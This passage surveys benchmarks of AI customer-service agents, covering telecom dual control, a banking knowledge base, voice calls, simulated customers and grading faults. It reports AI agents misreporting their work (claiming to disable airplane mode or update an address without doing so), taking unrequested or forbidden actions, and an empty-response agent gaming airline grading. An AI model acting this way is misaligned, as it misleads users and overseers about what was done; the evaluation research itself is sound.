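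Simulators also made false claims. One wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function that does so, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. In another run, the same model said a picture message had gone through when the phone's last check had failed, and an agent that believes this will stop looking for the problem.

Other simulated customers forgot or abandoned their goal, either by stopping too soon or by accepting an outcome that their instructions ruled out. These faults were much rarer, but they lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points on average. A researcher who didn't read the conversation would probably blame the agent for the failure.

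The customer made a fault in 24.4% of the successful runs. This figure is less certain than the agent's scores, because the same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and only one person checked a sample. The grader missed some faults. In 54 telecom conversations, the customer failed to carry out a required action, but 23 of those conversations still passed every criterion.

The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. Averaged over the four domains, GPT-5.5 as the agent scored 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer, and between 72.0% and 79.6% with the other six models. Even the range among those six is wider than many of the gaps between competing agents, so two scores are hard to compare if different models played the customer.

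### Giving the customer a phone

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. In technical support, customers often have to do something themselves, such as turning off airplane mode on their phone. τ²-bench therefore adds a telecom domain with dual control, in which both the agent and the simulated customer can act. The agent has 13 functions for the phone company's system, such as one that turns on roaming for a line. The customer has 30 functions for a mock phone, half of which change something while the rest only check it.

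Barres and colleagues expected the phone to make the simulated customer more reliable. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can call a function and report the answer, so it has less to remember or invent.

They describe the setting as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of acting step by step, in which each action changes the state of the world and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that whoever is acting sees only part of the state. "Decentralized" means that more than one party acts, each with its own view. In the telecom domain, the state has three parts:

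$$s = (s_{\text{company}},\; s_{\text{phone}},\; s_{\text{history}})$$

The state consists of the company's database, the phone's settings, and a record of everything the agent and the customer have done so far. At each turn, one of them makes a function call or sends a message. Only the side that made a function call sees its result, and a message goes to the other side. At the end, a reward function computes a single score for the run from the state.

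The agent therefore never sees $s_{\text{phone}}$ and learns about the phone only from the customer's messages. It can change the few settings that depend on the company's system, but it must persuade the customer to change the rest.

### Building one telecom task

A program assembles each task from small faults. Every fault comes with functions that cause it (initialization), functions that fix it (solution) and functions that check the result (assertion). In one task, John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for hours because of two faults:

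| | Airplane mode is on | SIM card is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | `turn_airplane_mode_on` | `unseat_sim_card` |
| Solution, by the customer | `toggle_airplane_mode` | `reseat_sim_card` |
| Assertion | `assert_service_status("connected")` | The same |

In a published run of this task, the agent identifies Smith, the simulated customer, and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. Smith checks the phone and sees that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. He reports only the airplane mode and the missing bars, which is all the agent asked about. The agent has him turn airplane mode off, but there is still no signal. It only then asks about the SIM card and has him take it out and put it back in, which connects the phone. An agent with direct access to the phone would have seen both faults in the first check.

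The program also tests each task it builds by running the initialization functions and then the solution functions. All the assertions must hold at the end, and the task must remain unsolved until the last solution function has run. This guarantees that every task has a solution and that the agent has to deal with every fault. Grading uses only the assertions, so the agent can solve the problem using any steps, in any order. As in the other domains, an agent that breaks a company rule along the way can still pass.

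### From 15 groups to 114 tasks

The faults belong to 15 groups. Faults in the same group are alternatives or exclude each other, so a task contains at most one from each group. If $m$ groups contain $n_1, \dots, n_m$ faults, the number of possible tasks is

$$(n_1+1)(n_2+1)\cdots(n_m+1) - 1$$

The added 1 in each bracket is the option of taking no fault from that group, and the final subtraction removes the task with no faults. If one group has two faults and another has one, the formula gives 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 tasks. Combining all 15 groups freely would give at least 32,767 tasks, but the program produced 2,285, so it must also restrict which groups can go together. Each task starts from one of three complaints: no service, bad mobile data, or picture messages that won't send.

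The standard test uses 114 of these, chosen to balance the types of complaint and the number of faults. Of the 114 tasks, 29 are about service, 36 about mobile data and 49 about picture messages. Each task has two to nine faults, and the longest takes 12 actions. The picture message tasks are the hardest because picture messages need working service and often working data, so the agent may have to fix those first.

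### The 2025 results

GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 42% of the telecom tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49%. GPT-4.1 also played the customer. Each agent ran every task four times.

Barres and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty came from guiding a customer by also testing agents without one. In this version, the agent received a ticket describing the problem and controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower when it had to guide a customer, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower.

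Bad instructions from the agent caused only some of these losses. With a customer, the agent also had to find out details that the ticket would have contained, and some runs failed because the customer made a mistake.

In another version, the agent received the correct sequence of actions in advance but still had to get the customer to carry out their part. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so working out the solution had also been difficult.

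In 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini completed almost none of the tasks that involved a customer and required more than seven actions. They did better without a customer, but the advantage shrank from 30 or 40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones.

Some of the simulated customers also had a personality. The easy one was a 41-year-old office administrator who listens patiently. The hard one was a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and may worry about losing her photos when the agent asks her to restart the phone. Agents generally did better with the administrator than with the librarian. Surprisingly, they did no better, and sometimes worse, with customers who had no described personality than with the librarian.

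### How often the simulator made mistakes

Barres and colleagues also took 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both roles and had two human annotators check each one for mistakes by the customer. They called a mistake critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations | Any error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
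| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

According to the caption of the paper's table, the annotators reported no critical errors in telecom. The caption is probably wrong, because the table lists three and the main text gives 6%.

The telecom customer made far fewer errors overall, which supports the idea that a phone constrains the simulator's behavior. The evidence on critical errors is weak, because retail and telecom differ by only three conversations.

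The 2026 results from Jain and Sandhu show the opposite, with all seven simulators following their instructions least often in telecom. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every criterion in 91% of retail conversations but only 47% of telecom ones. The two studies used different simulators and standards, and a grader that checks every criterion may mark early disclosures as failures when a human annotator would let them pass. A phone may well keep the simulator from making some things up, but it also gives the simulator more details to reveal too early and more actions to get wrong.

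### Telecom scores in 2026

By early 2026, the best agents completed nearly all the telecom tasks. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.25% on telecom, averaged over five runs per task, and 91.89% on retail. It left out the airline domain because the benchmark's airline policy still had loopholes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports telecom scores of 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer.

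Models from outside the leading labs are also at the top. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%.

A score of 98% means only about two failures in 114 tasks, so agents now complete the long tasks that GPT-4.1 failed. They can find several faults in a row and talk a cooperative customer through fixing them.

But the test no longer distinguishes between good agents. At 98%, one pass through the tasks has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is larger than most gaps between the leaders. Differences in setup may affect scores more. OpenAI used the original prompts and left out other labs' results because those labs had adjusted their prompts. Anthropic lists the older GPT-5.2 at 98.7%, six points above GPT-5.4, and a change in prompts is a more likely explanation than a worse model.

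The simulator affects scores here too. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the GPT-5.5 agent scored between 83.3% and 96.5% on the same 114 tasks with different simulators. Its reasoning setting was somewhat lower than that of OpenAI's agent, but it was the same with every simulator.

The 2025 audit found critical errors by the simulated customer in three of 50 conversations, or 6%. No agent can complete a task after such an error, so that rate would limit agents to about 94%. But GPT-5.5 reached 98.0% with the original prompts and the same model playing the customer. The audit's sample was small, so the true error rate may have been closer to 2% all along. A better agent may also give clearer instructions, which leave the customer fewer chances to make mistakes.

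Near-perfect scores are weak evidence that an agent would do well at other kinds of customer support. The faults come from a short list, the company's policy explains how to diagnose them, and the tasks have been public since 2025, so models may have trained on them. The simulated customers are also much easier to deal with than real people.

### Real people in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulator with people. They recruited 451 participants, gave them the hidden instructions for τ-bench's 165 original tasks, and had three people attempt each task with an agent built on GPT-5.2. They then ran the same agent with 31 simulators.

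The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one.

People wrote differently from the models. Short messages made up 29% of the participants' turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's, and participants were polite in 15% of their turns, against 49% for GPT-4o. Some simulators put more names and numbers in each message than people did. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or accuse the agent, while simulators often politely suggested another approach.

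Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". The behavior they found fits this, but it may not explain the whole gap. The participants were crowd workers playing a part, and some may have forgotten a request or misread an instruction. The database check would then fail the run even if the agent had done everything the person asked. Agents scored lower with four models specially trained to imitate users than with people, and the researchers attribute this to a similar problem, the models' trouble following instructions.

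Making simulators more human is difficult. The researchers wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about the participants. Some of the model's behavior became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with one another scored 92.7.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators stand in equally well for everyone. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran GPT-4o five times on each task with a simulated customer and took three tasks at each success rate from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5.

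By design, the simulated success rate on these tasks averages 50%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

Part of the first difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks in the "0%" group were not impossible. The choice of tasks can't explain the second difference. GPT-4o completed about 68% of all retail tasks with a simulated customer, so if luck had distorted the middle group, new runs should have landed closer to that average, but they landed further below it.

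Success also depended on how the customer spoke. Among the US participants, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after accounting for age, education and experience with AI. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. Differences between the four countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

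A company that tested this agent only with the standard simulator would not have seen the gap between dialects. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers test broadly with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

### Customers with feelings

Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated customers less accommodating in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, released in October. The benchmark has 580 tasks in ten domains, including telehealth, banking and travel. Each customer has one of 22 emotions from five families (anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment), combined with different degrees of politeness, urgency and trust. The emotion stays the same throughout the conversation, but the customer expresses it differently depending on what the agent does.

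Most importantly, the customer can give up. If the agent keeps asking unnecessary questions or makes no progress, the simulator can end the conversation by writing a marker, and the agent fails even if it would have completed the task a few turns later. In τ-bench, an agent can ask as many questions as its action limit allows.

When GLM-5.2 simulated the customer, the best agent was GLM-5.3, which succeeded in 78.6% of its runs and had a pass^3 of 66.5%. When an older model, Qwen3-235B, simulated the customer on the same tasks, GLM-5.3's pass^3 fell to 31.7%. The best agent was then DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which succeeded in 55.9% of its runs and had a pass^3 of 32.2%.

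An agent's score here depends heavily on which model acts out the customer's emotions. The scores also don't show how much of the difficulty comes from emotion, because the tasks are longer than τ-bench's. Their correct solutions average 6.5 function calls, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench. The tasks seem sound. The researchers reviewed all 580 by hand and corrected 101, and a person completed a selection of the tasks that every model had failed.

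### Customers on the telephone

Many customers call instead of typing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench into phone calls. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, and other software turns them into speech, adds background noise and degrades the sound to telephone quality. The caller and the agent exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so either can interrupt the other.

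The researchers tested voice agents from three companies under two conditions. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, there was no background noise and nobody interrupted the agent. The realistic condition added varied accents, street noise, dropped audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room.

| Agent | All tasks, clean | All tasks, realistic | Telecom, clean | Telecom, realistic |
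|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 28% | 21% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-5, by text | 85% | | 90% | |

Text agents do better than voice agents partly because some text models, such as GPT-5, can reason through a problem before they answer, while a voice agent has to reply within a second or so. GPT-4.1, a text model without this kind of reasoning, completed 54% of the tasks, barely more than xAI's voice agent did in the clean condition.

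The researchers then added the difficulties one at a time in the retail domain. Accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The drops varied widely between companies. For example, accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the results for real speakers may differ.

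Two people reviewed 91 failed calls on tasks that agents could complete under easier conditions. They blamed the agent for 79% of the failures on tasks that were hard even with clean audio, and for 90% of those on tasks that became hard only with realistic audio. They blamed the simulated caller for the rest. Agents most often got stuck at the start of the call, when they misheard a name or email address even after the caller spelled it out. In one call, an agent said it had updated the customer's address but had not run the function that changes it.

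Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of the increase came from a single xAI model that can reason during a call, which supports the idea that limited reasoning had been holding voice agents back.

The simulated caller is still easier to serve than a real one. It reads a transcript of the agent's words, so it never mishears. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it is also more patient than real callers and has a perfect memory.

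## Finding the rules in company documents

A τ-bench agent for the shop or the airline has all the rules in its prompt, and a WorkArena++ ticket refers the agent to the article it needs. Real companies often spread their rules over hundreds of documents, and customers don't know which one applies to them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this situation that Sierra released in March 2026. The test adds 97 tasks in which the agent works for an invented bank, Rho-Bank.

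The bank's knowledge base has 698 documents containing about 195,000 tokens. Some describe products, such as savings accounts and credit cards, and others are internal procedures that customers never see. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, though the longest takes 33.

### Tools the agent has to discover

The agent starts with 14 tools, including ones that look up a customer and check the time. Another 51, called discoverable tools, appear only in the documents. To use one, the agent has to find its name, unlock it and call it. The names end in four-digit numbers, as in `close_bank_account_7392`, so they are hard to guess. Some discoverable tools are for the customer, so the agent hands them over and explains how to use them.

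An agent that never finds the document on closing accounts therefore can't close one, and the database check will detect the failed search.

### One task, from search to database

In one task, a customer called Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. A correct run goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent verifies Nakamura's identity, which requires two of four details (date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address), and logs the verification.
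2. It searches the documents and finds the bank's procedure for customers who want to close a card. Nakamura can't close the card if there is an open dispute, a replacement card on its way or an unpaid balance, or if the account is too new.
3. It unlocks the tools for these checks and finds a balance of $75. Nakamura agrees to pay it from a checking account, and the agent makes the payment.
4. It checks whether Nakamura gave a reason for closing the card in the past year. If so, the agent would have to skip any offers meant to keep the customer.
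5. It asks why Nakamura wants to close the card and records "annual_fee" as the reason.
6. Under the procedure, customers of at least two years who object to the fee can have it waived for a year. Nakamura opened the account three years ago and accepts the offer. The agent sets a flag on the account that expires in exactly one year.

The simulated customer's instructions forbid asking for the waiver, because Nakamura doesn't know it exists. An agent that closes the card, as the customer asked, fails the task.

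The correct solution uses seven discoverable tools, four of which only look things up. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that skips any step fails, including a lookup. Comparing databases would not normally reveal a skipped lookup, and it doesn't on the airline tasks. It probably does on the banking tasks because unlocking a tool leaves a record, since the agent's prompt warns that unlocking unused tools causes problems in the database's logs. If so, the banking tasks are stricter about required checks, but an agent may also fail when its only mistake is unlocking an extra tool.

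### How the researchers built the bank

To keep the 698 documents from contradicting each other, the researchers started from a structured specification. Language models listed kinds of products, the products of each kind, and the properties of each product, such as its annual fee or interest rate, and gave each property a value. The models then proposed document titles, decided which values belonged under each title, and wrote the articles. The researchers used four different models to vary the documents' style.

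They then wrote the tasks by hand, with help from language models, and added or changed documents where a task required it. They also used the specification to check that a recommendation task had only one right answer. For example, if a customer wants a savings account with early direct deposit, no overdraft fees and certain limits on the interest rate, a program can search the specification and confirm that exactly one account fits.

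For each task, the researchers listed the smallest set of documents an agent needs to complete it. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked this list and the expected final database, and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. After the main experiments, the researchers went through the agents' runs again to look for shortcuts.

Some faults remained. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the test in a UK government collection, notes that the original database has no table for one tool to store reports of incorrect interest. The tool appears to work but stores nothing. *Tau2* concludes that this doesn't affect scores, because the correct solution's database also lacks the report. But that means comparing the databases can't show whether an agent filed the report.

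### Ways to search

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of giving agents access to the documents:

- **Embeddings.** A separate model turns each document and each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search tool returns the ten documents closest to the query. The researchers tried two embedding models.
- **Keyword search.** A formula called BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with more weight on rare words. This tool also returns ten documents.
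- **A terminal.** The documents are files in a folder, and the agent explores them with ordinary commands, such as `grep`, which finds every line that contains a given word.
- **Everything in the prompt.** The agent receives all 698 documents at the start.
- **Only the needed documents.** The agent receives the reviewed list for its task, so it has nothing to search for.

Each agent ran every task four times. The table gives the average success rates, with the better of the two embedding models.

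| Agent | Embeddings | Keywords | Terminal | Needed documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 24.7% | 24.5% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 12.4% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.9% | 13.7% | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 36.3% |

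The best result with search was 25.5%, for GPT-5.2 with a terminal. That is only one point higher than the same model scored with keyword search, which is less than the standard error of about two points. Across all the models, however, the terminal did better than the other search tools, and the difference was statistically significant. A terminal seems to help only models that can plan their own searches. The two Claude models gained the most from it, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gained nothing over embeddings, and the much older GPT-4o did worse with a terminal than with any other search tool.

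It also takes longer. Agents ran an average of 28.8 commands per task in the terminal, compared with about ten searches with embeddings. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was by far the slowest, taking a median of 187 seconds to reply to a customer's message, which is longer than most customers would wait for each answer. Claude Opus 4.5 took 21 seconds and scored about the same, but cost twice as much per task ($4.36 against $2.15). These times depend partly on how busy each company's servers were.

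Putting all the documents in the prompt worked badly. GPT-5.2 scored 11.9%, less than half its score with search, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 11.1%. The knowledge base was too long for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt contained every rule, along with hundreds of documents about similar products that did not apply. With no documents, agents scored between 0.8% and 2.3%. They scored above zero because two of the tasks test whether the agent admits that it can't find an answer.

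Shi and colleagues had a language model filter the search results, added `grep` to the other search tools, and varied the number of documents per search from five to 20. None of these changes made a significant difference to the success rate. They also let agents in the terminal take notes. GPT-5.2 never did, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro occasionally wrote notes but never read them.

### Why better search would not be enough

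Supplying the right documents did not fix most of the agents' failures, so difficulty finding documents was not the main cause. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score with the documents supplied, but it failed 60% of its runs and succeeded in all four runs on only 26.8% of the tasks.

Giving the agent the documents, instead of having it search for them with the terminal, removed about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and a tenth of GPT-5.2's. A better search tool may help less than this, because supplying the documents also spared the agent the distraction of irrelevant ones.

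How well an agent searched also did not reliably predict its score. With the same embedding model, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the needed documents and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning found 43%, yet GPT-5.2 completed more tasks (23.5% against 18.3%). Reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.2's score even when it was given the needed documents, from 15.7% to 32.7%.

In one recommendation task, an agent can read all the right documents and still recommend the wrong account if it doesn't check the date. The owner of a design studio wants one business checking account and one business savings account, and gradually mentions her requirements. These leave three of the eight checking accounts and three of the seven savings accounts. To choose among those, the agent has to apply the bank's current promotions. The knowledge base has notices for October and November, but the October promotions, which favor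 different accounts, ended two days before the conversation.

Mistakes by the simulated customer explain few of the failures. Two annotators with customer service experience read 194 conversations and found only four in which the customer made a mistake that could prevent success. Errors in the tasks or the grading may explain some of the other failures, since Sierra later corrected both.

### How the agents failed

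Shi and colleagues had language models explain why each run failed and then grouped the explanations, so the percentages are rough. The four groups they describe account for less than half of the failures.

In about 23% of the failures, the agent searched badly or assumed something it should have checked. For example, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, without saying what type of account. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the bank also pays referral bonuses for other accounts. They could have asked the customer or searched more widely.

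Another 14.5% came from products that affect each other. In one task, a customer wants the highest interest on savings and is willing to open other products to get it. Some documents advertise a higher rate for customers who combine a savings account with a certain credit card. Many agents recommended this combination, but a different savings account paid more without any bonus.

About 5% of the failures happened because agents did things in the wrong order. For example, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

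In a harder task of this type, Jordan Chen wants to close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account called Evergreen, and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone who has a closed account. It also requires a customer to have held an account for 14 days before opening savings, and without Evergreen, Chen's only remaining account would be 12 days old. The agent has to open both new accounts, move the money, and then close the old ones. The bank's rules are in separate documents, and Chen objects to the change of order until the agent explains it.

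In about 4% of the failures, the agent accepted a claim it could have checked. In one task, the agent filed a dispute, and the bank's system showed it was still under review. The customer later said all the disputes had been approved and asked for the money. Many agents paid it without checking.

### Scores since March

Newer models soon did better. In May, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which could choose between keyword search, embeddings and a terminal. It completed 20.6% of the tasks in all four runs, compared with 13.4% for GPT-5.2 with embeddings. Sierra describes this as more than double the earlier 9.3%, which was GPT-5.2's lower result with a terminal.

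GPT-5.5 also made fewer searches per task than GPT-5.2 (9.1 versus 19.4). According to Sierra, its queries were more precise, and it searched again when the conversation changed. If a frustrated customer mentioned a medical emergency, for instance, it looked for a procedure that covered it, while weaker agents continued with their original plan. Some weaker agents also took actions nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute after correctly replacing a card.

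In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced τ²-bench's telecom tasks in its Intelligence Index with the banking tasks. It wanted harder, more realistic tasks that better separate the top models. The banking tasks counted for 14% of the index.

In August, Artificial Analysis switched to a corrected version, with updated tasks and a grader that no longer misjudged some runs in which the agent recovered from a problem. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but banking was only 14% of the index, so a model's banking score could have changed by several points.

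Then, in September, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks with AutomationBench, which tests work across several business applications. It cited the broader range of workflows, and it also wanted more tests with private tasks, which developers can't train their models on. Its changes that month were also meant to reduce saturation, where scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models, though saturation is very unlikely to have been the main problem with the banking tasks.

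Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, its results page for these tasks, lists Qwen3.8 Max highest at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These three are effectively tied, since one task is worth about one point. Some of the rise since May may come from the corrected tasks and grading rather than better agents. But these agents had to find the documents themselves and still scored well above the 39.7% that Claude Opus 4.5 reached when given them, so they are probably much better at applying the rules as well as finding them.

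The best agents of December 2026 may score higher still. The banking tasks are not on Artificial Analysis's full list of current tests, so it has probably stopped testing new models on them.

Scores from different sources can be hard to compare because the search tools vary. The Inspect Evals version, for example, gives agents only a `grep` tool by default, and according to its documentation, its results are not comparable with those on Sierra's leaderboard.

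### Learning from feedback

In all these tests, an agent that fails a task starts the next run with no memory of what went wrong. A company's agent could do better, because the company often finds out later whether the agent handled a case correctly. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested in July whether agents can learn from this feedback. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used.

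Agents ran each of the 97 tasks four times and could search the bank's documents by keyword. Some also had a memory, which started empty and grew over the runs while the model itself stayed the same. After each run, these agents learned whether they had succeeded and wrote a short lesson that they could look up in later runs. In the version with corrections, an agent that had failed also received the correct sequence of actions and then wrote a rule of the form "when the customer is in this situation, do this".

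| Agent | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Also given corrections | Reading the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not run | 39.7% | 31.4% |

These are averages over the four runs. Agents that started with an empty memory did only about as well on the first run as agents without one, which lowers their averages. By the fourth run, Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections completed 48 of the 97 tasks, up from 26 in the first. Mistral Large went from 9 to 23. It did even better when it read the lessons that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, probably because Claude had solved many more of the tasks.

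With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without a memory. Not all of these successes were due to learning, since the published results for each run show that it solved three of the 22 tasks on its first attempt, before receiving any feedback on them.

Pass^4 is a bad measure of this kind of learning because an agent that fails a task once, learns from the correction and then succeeds three times still scores zero on that task. Mistral Large accordingly had the same pass^4, 3.1%, with no memory and with both kinds of feedback.

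The agents may have simply memorized the answers, since they saw each task four times and received the solution after a failure. Tablan and colleagues argue that they didn't, because the lessons are general rules, the simulated customer words things differently each time, and one model can use another's lessons. But the models shared lessons about the same 97 tasks, so success with another model's lessons doesn't show that they would help with new tasks.

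The agents' first attempts suggest that lessons from other tasks wouldn't help much. The agents attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the later tasks the memory already held lessons from most of the others. Yet the agents did no better on their first attempts than agents without a memory. The researchers think this is because each task depends on its own rule. They also say the study doesn't measure how well the lessons apply to unfamiliar types of task.

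Remembering solutions would still be useful for a company whose customers often have the same problems. But the agents in this study always received correct feedback immediately, while a real company's feedback may be late, missing or wrong. A mistaken correction could teach an agent to repeat an error with every customer who has that problem, and the researchers did not test how often this would happen.

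## Errors in tasks and grading

The answer key was wrong for many of τ-bench's original airline tasks. Learning from a benchmark's answer key, as the agents in the memory study did, helps only if the key is right.

A faulty answer key can pass an agent that should fail. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task in which a customer's flight was delayed, but the customer doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows the agent to send a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key included one for $150. As a result, an agent passed if it broke the policy by sending the certificate and failed if it followed the policy.

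The grading software can also fail a correct run because of how it checks numbers. In another task, the agent has to downgrade five reservations and tell the customer how much this saves. An agent that reports $23,552.50 fails because the software searches its messages for "23553", according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026). OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to models from many providers, runs the airline tasks regularly.

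Some tasks are impossible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that the date of birth in one task's answer key differs from the one the agent's function returns, so an agent that copies the returned date cannot match the key.

### Credit for doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 study, had completed 35.2% of the airline tasks.

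Many airline customers ask for something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. The silent agent gets full credit on these tasks if it doesn't also have to state a particular fact. It rarely passes the shop's tasks, because most of the shop's customers want something the shop allows.

Some of the silent agent's passes may also have come from faulty answer keys. Cuadron and colleagues found at least three airline tasks in which the key listed no actions although the agent should have acted for the customer. In one, the customer would pay at most $100 to change a flight and otherwise wanted a new basic economy ticket. The change cost more than $100, but the key left out the new booking.

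The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o was useless, because the gap of about three points could easily be chance and the two agents earned their scores on different tasks. GPT-4o could pass tasks that require a change, which the silent agent can't, but it could also lose credit by making a forbidden change. Weak models make forbidden changes often enough to score below the silent agent. For instance, GPT-4o-mini refused a forbidden cancellation in one of OpenRouter's runs, but in another it cancelled the same reservation and promised a $208 refund.

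Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark builders. For graders that compare final states, the checklist requires a correct state too complex for an agent to reach by trivial means, and an answer key that includes every state a successful agent could produce. A task where the agent should refuse can't meet the first requirement, because the correct outcome is no change. The grader would have to check something else, such as whether the agent looked up the booking and told the customer that the request was against the rules. Some τ²-bench tasks include a note that the agent should refuse, but OpenRouter's grader doesn't use it.

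Researchers could also publish the silent agent's score beside the others, or report refusals and changes separately, as Kang and colleagues did. Either would show readers that the baseline on the original airline tasks is 38%.

### Reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University or the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for faulty tasks by reading logs, which record what an agent received, did and produced. The logs came from runs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on all 50 original airline tasks.

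The researchers started with tasks that agents completed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these to write a procedure for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied this procedure to the failed runs, with access to the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task themselves.

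They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key cancels a basic economy ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't specify which one |
| The database, a function or the grader has an error | 8 | A function for upgrading the cabin changes only the price |

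Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* puts the number of faulty tasks at 24. Amazon's researchers, Cuadron and colleagues, had flagged the same number, and Princeton's page links to their paper, so it probably uses their list. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. They flagged 29 tasks between them, including 20 that both flagged.

Language models flagged many more tasks as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and the Princeton team considered about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's to be valid. There is no exact count of faulty tasks, because deciding whether an instruction is ambiguous or just difficult is partly a matter of judgment.

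When Kirgis and colleagues left out the 25 tasks they identified as faulty, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

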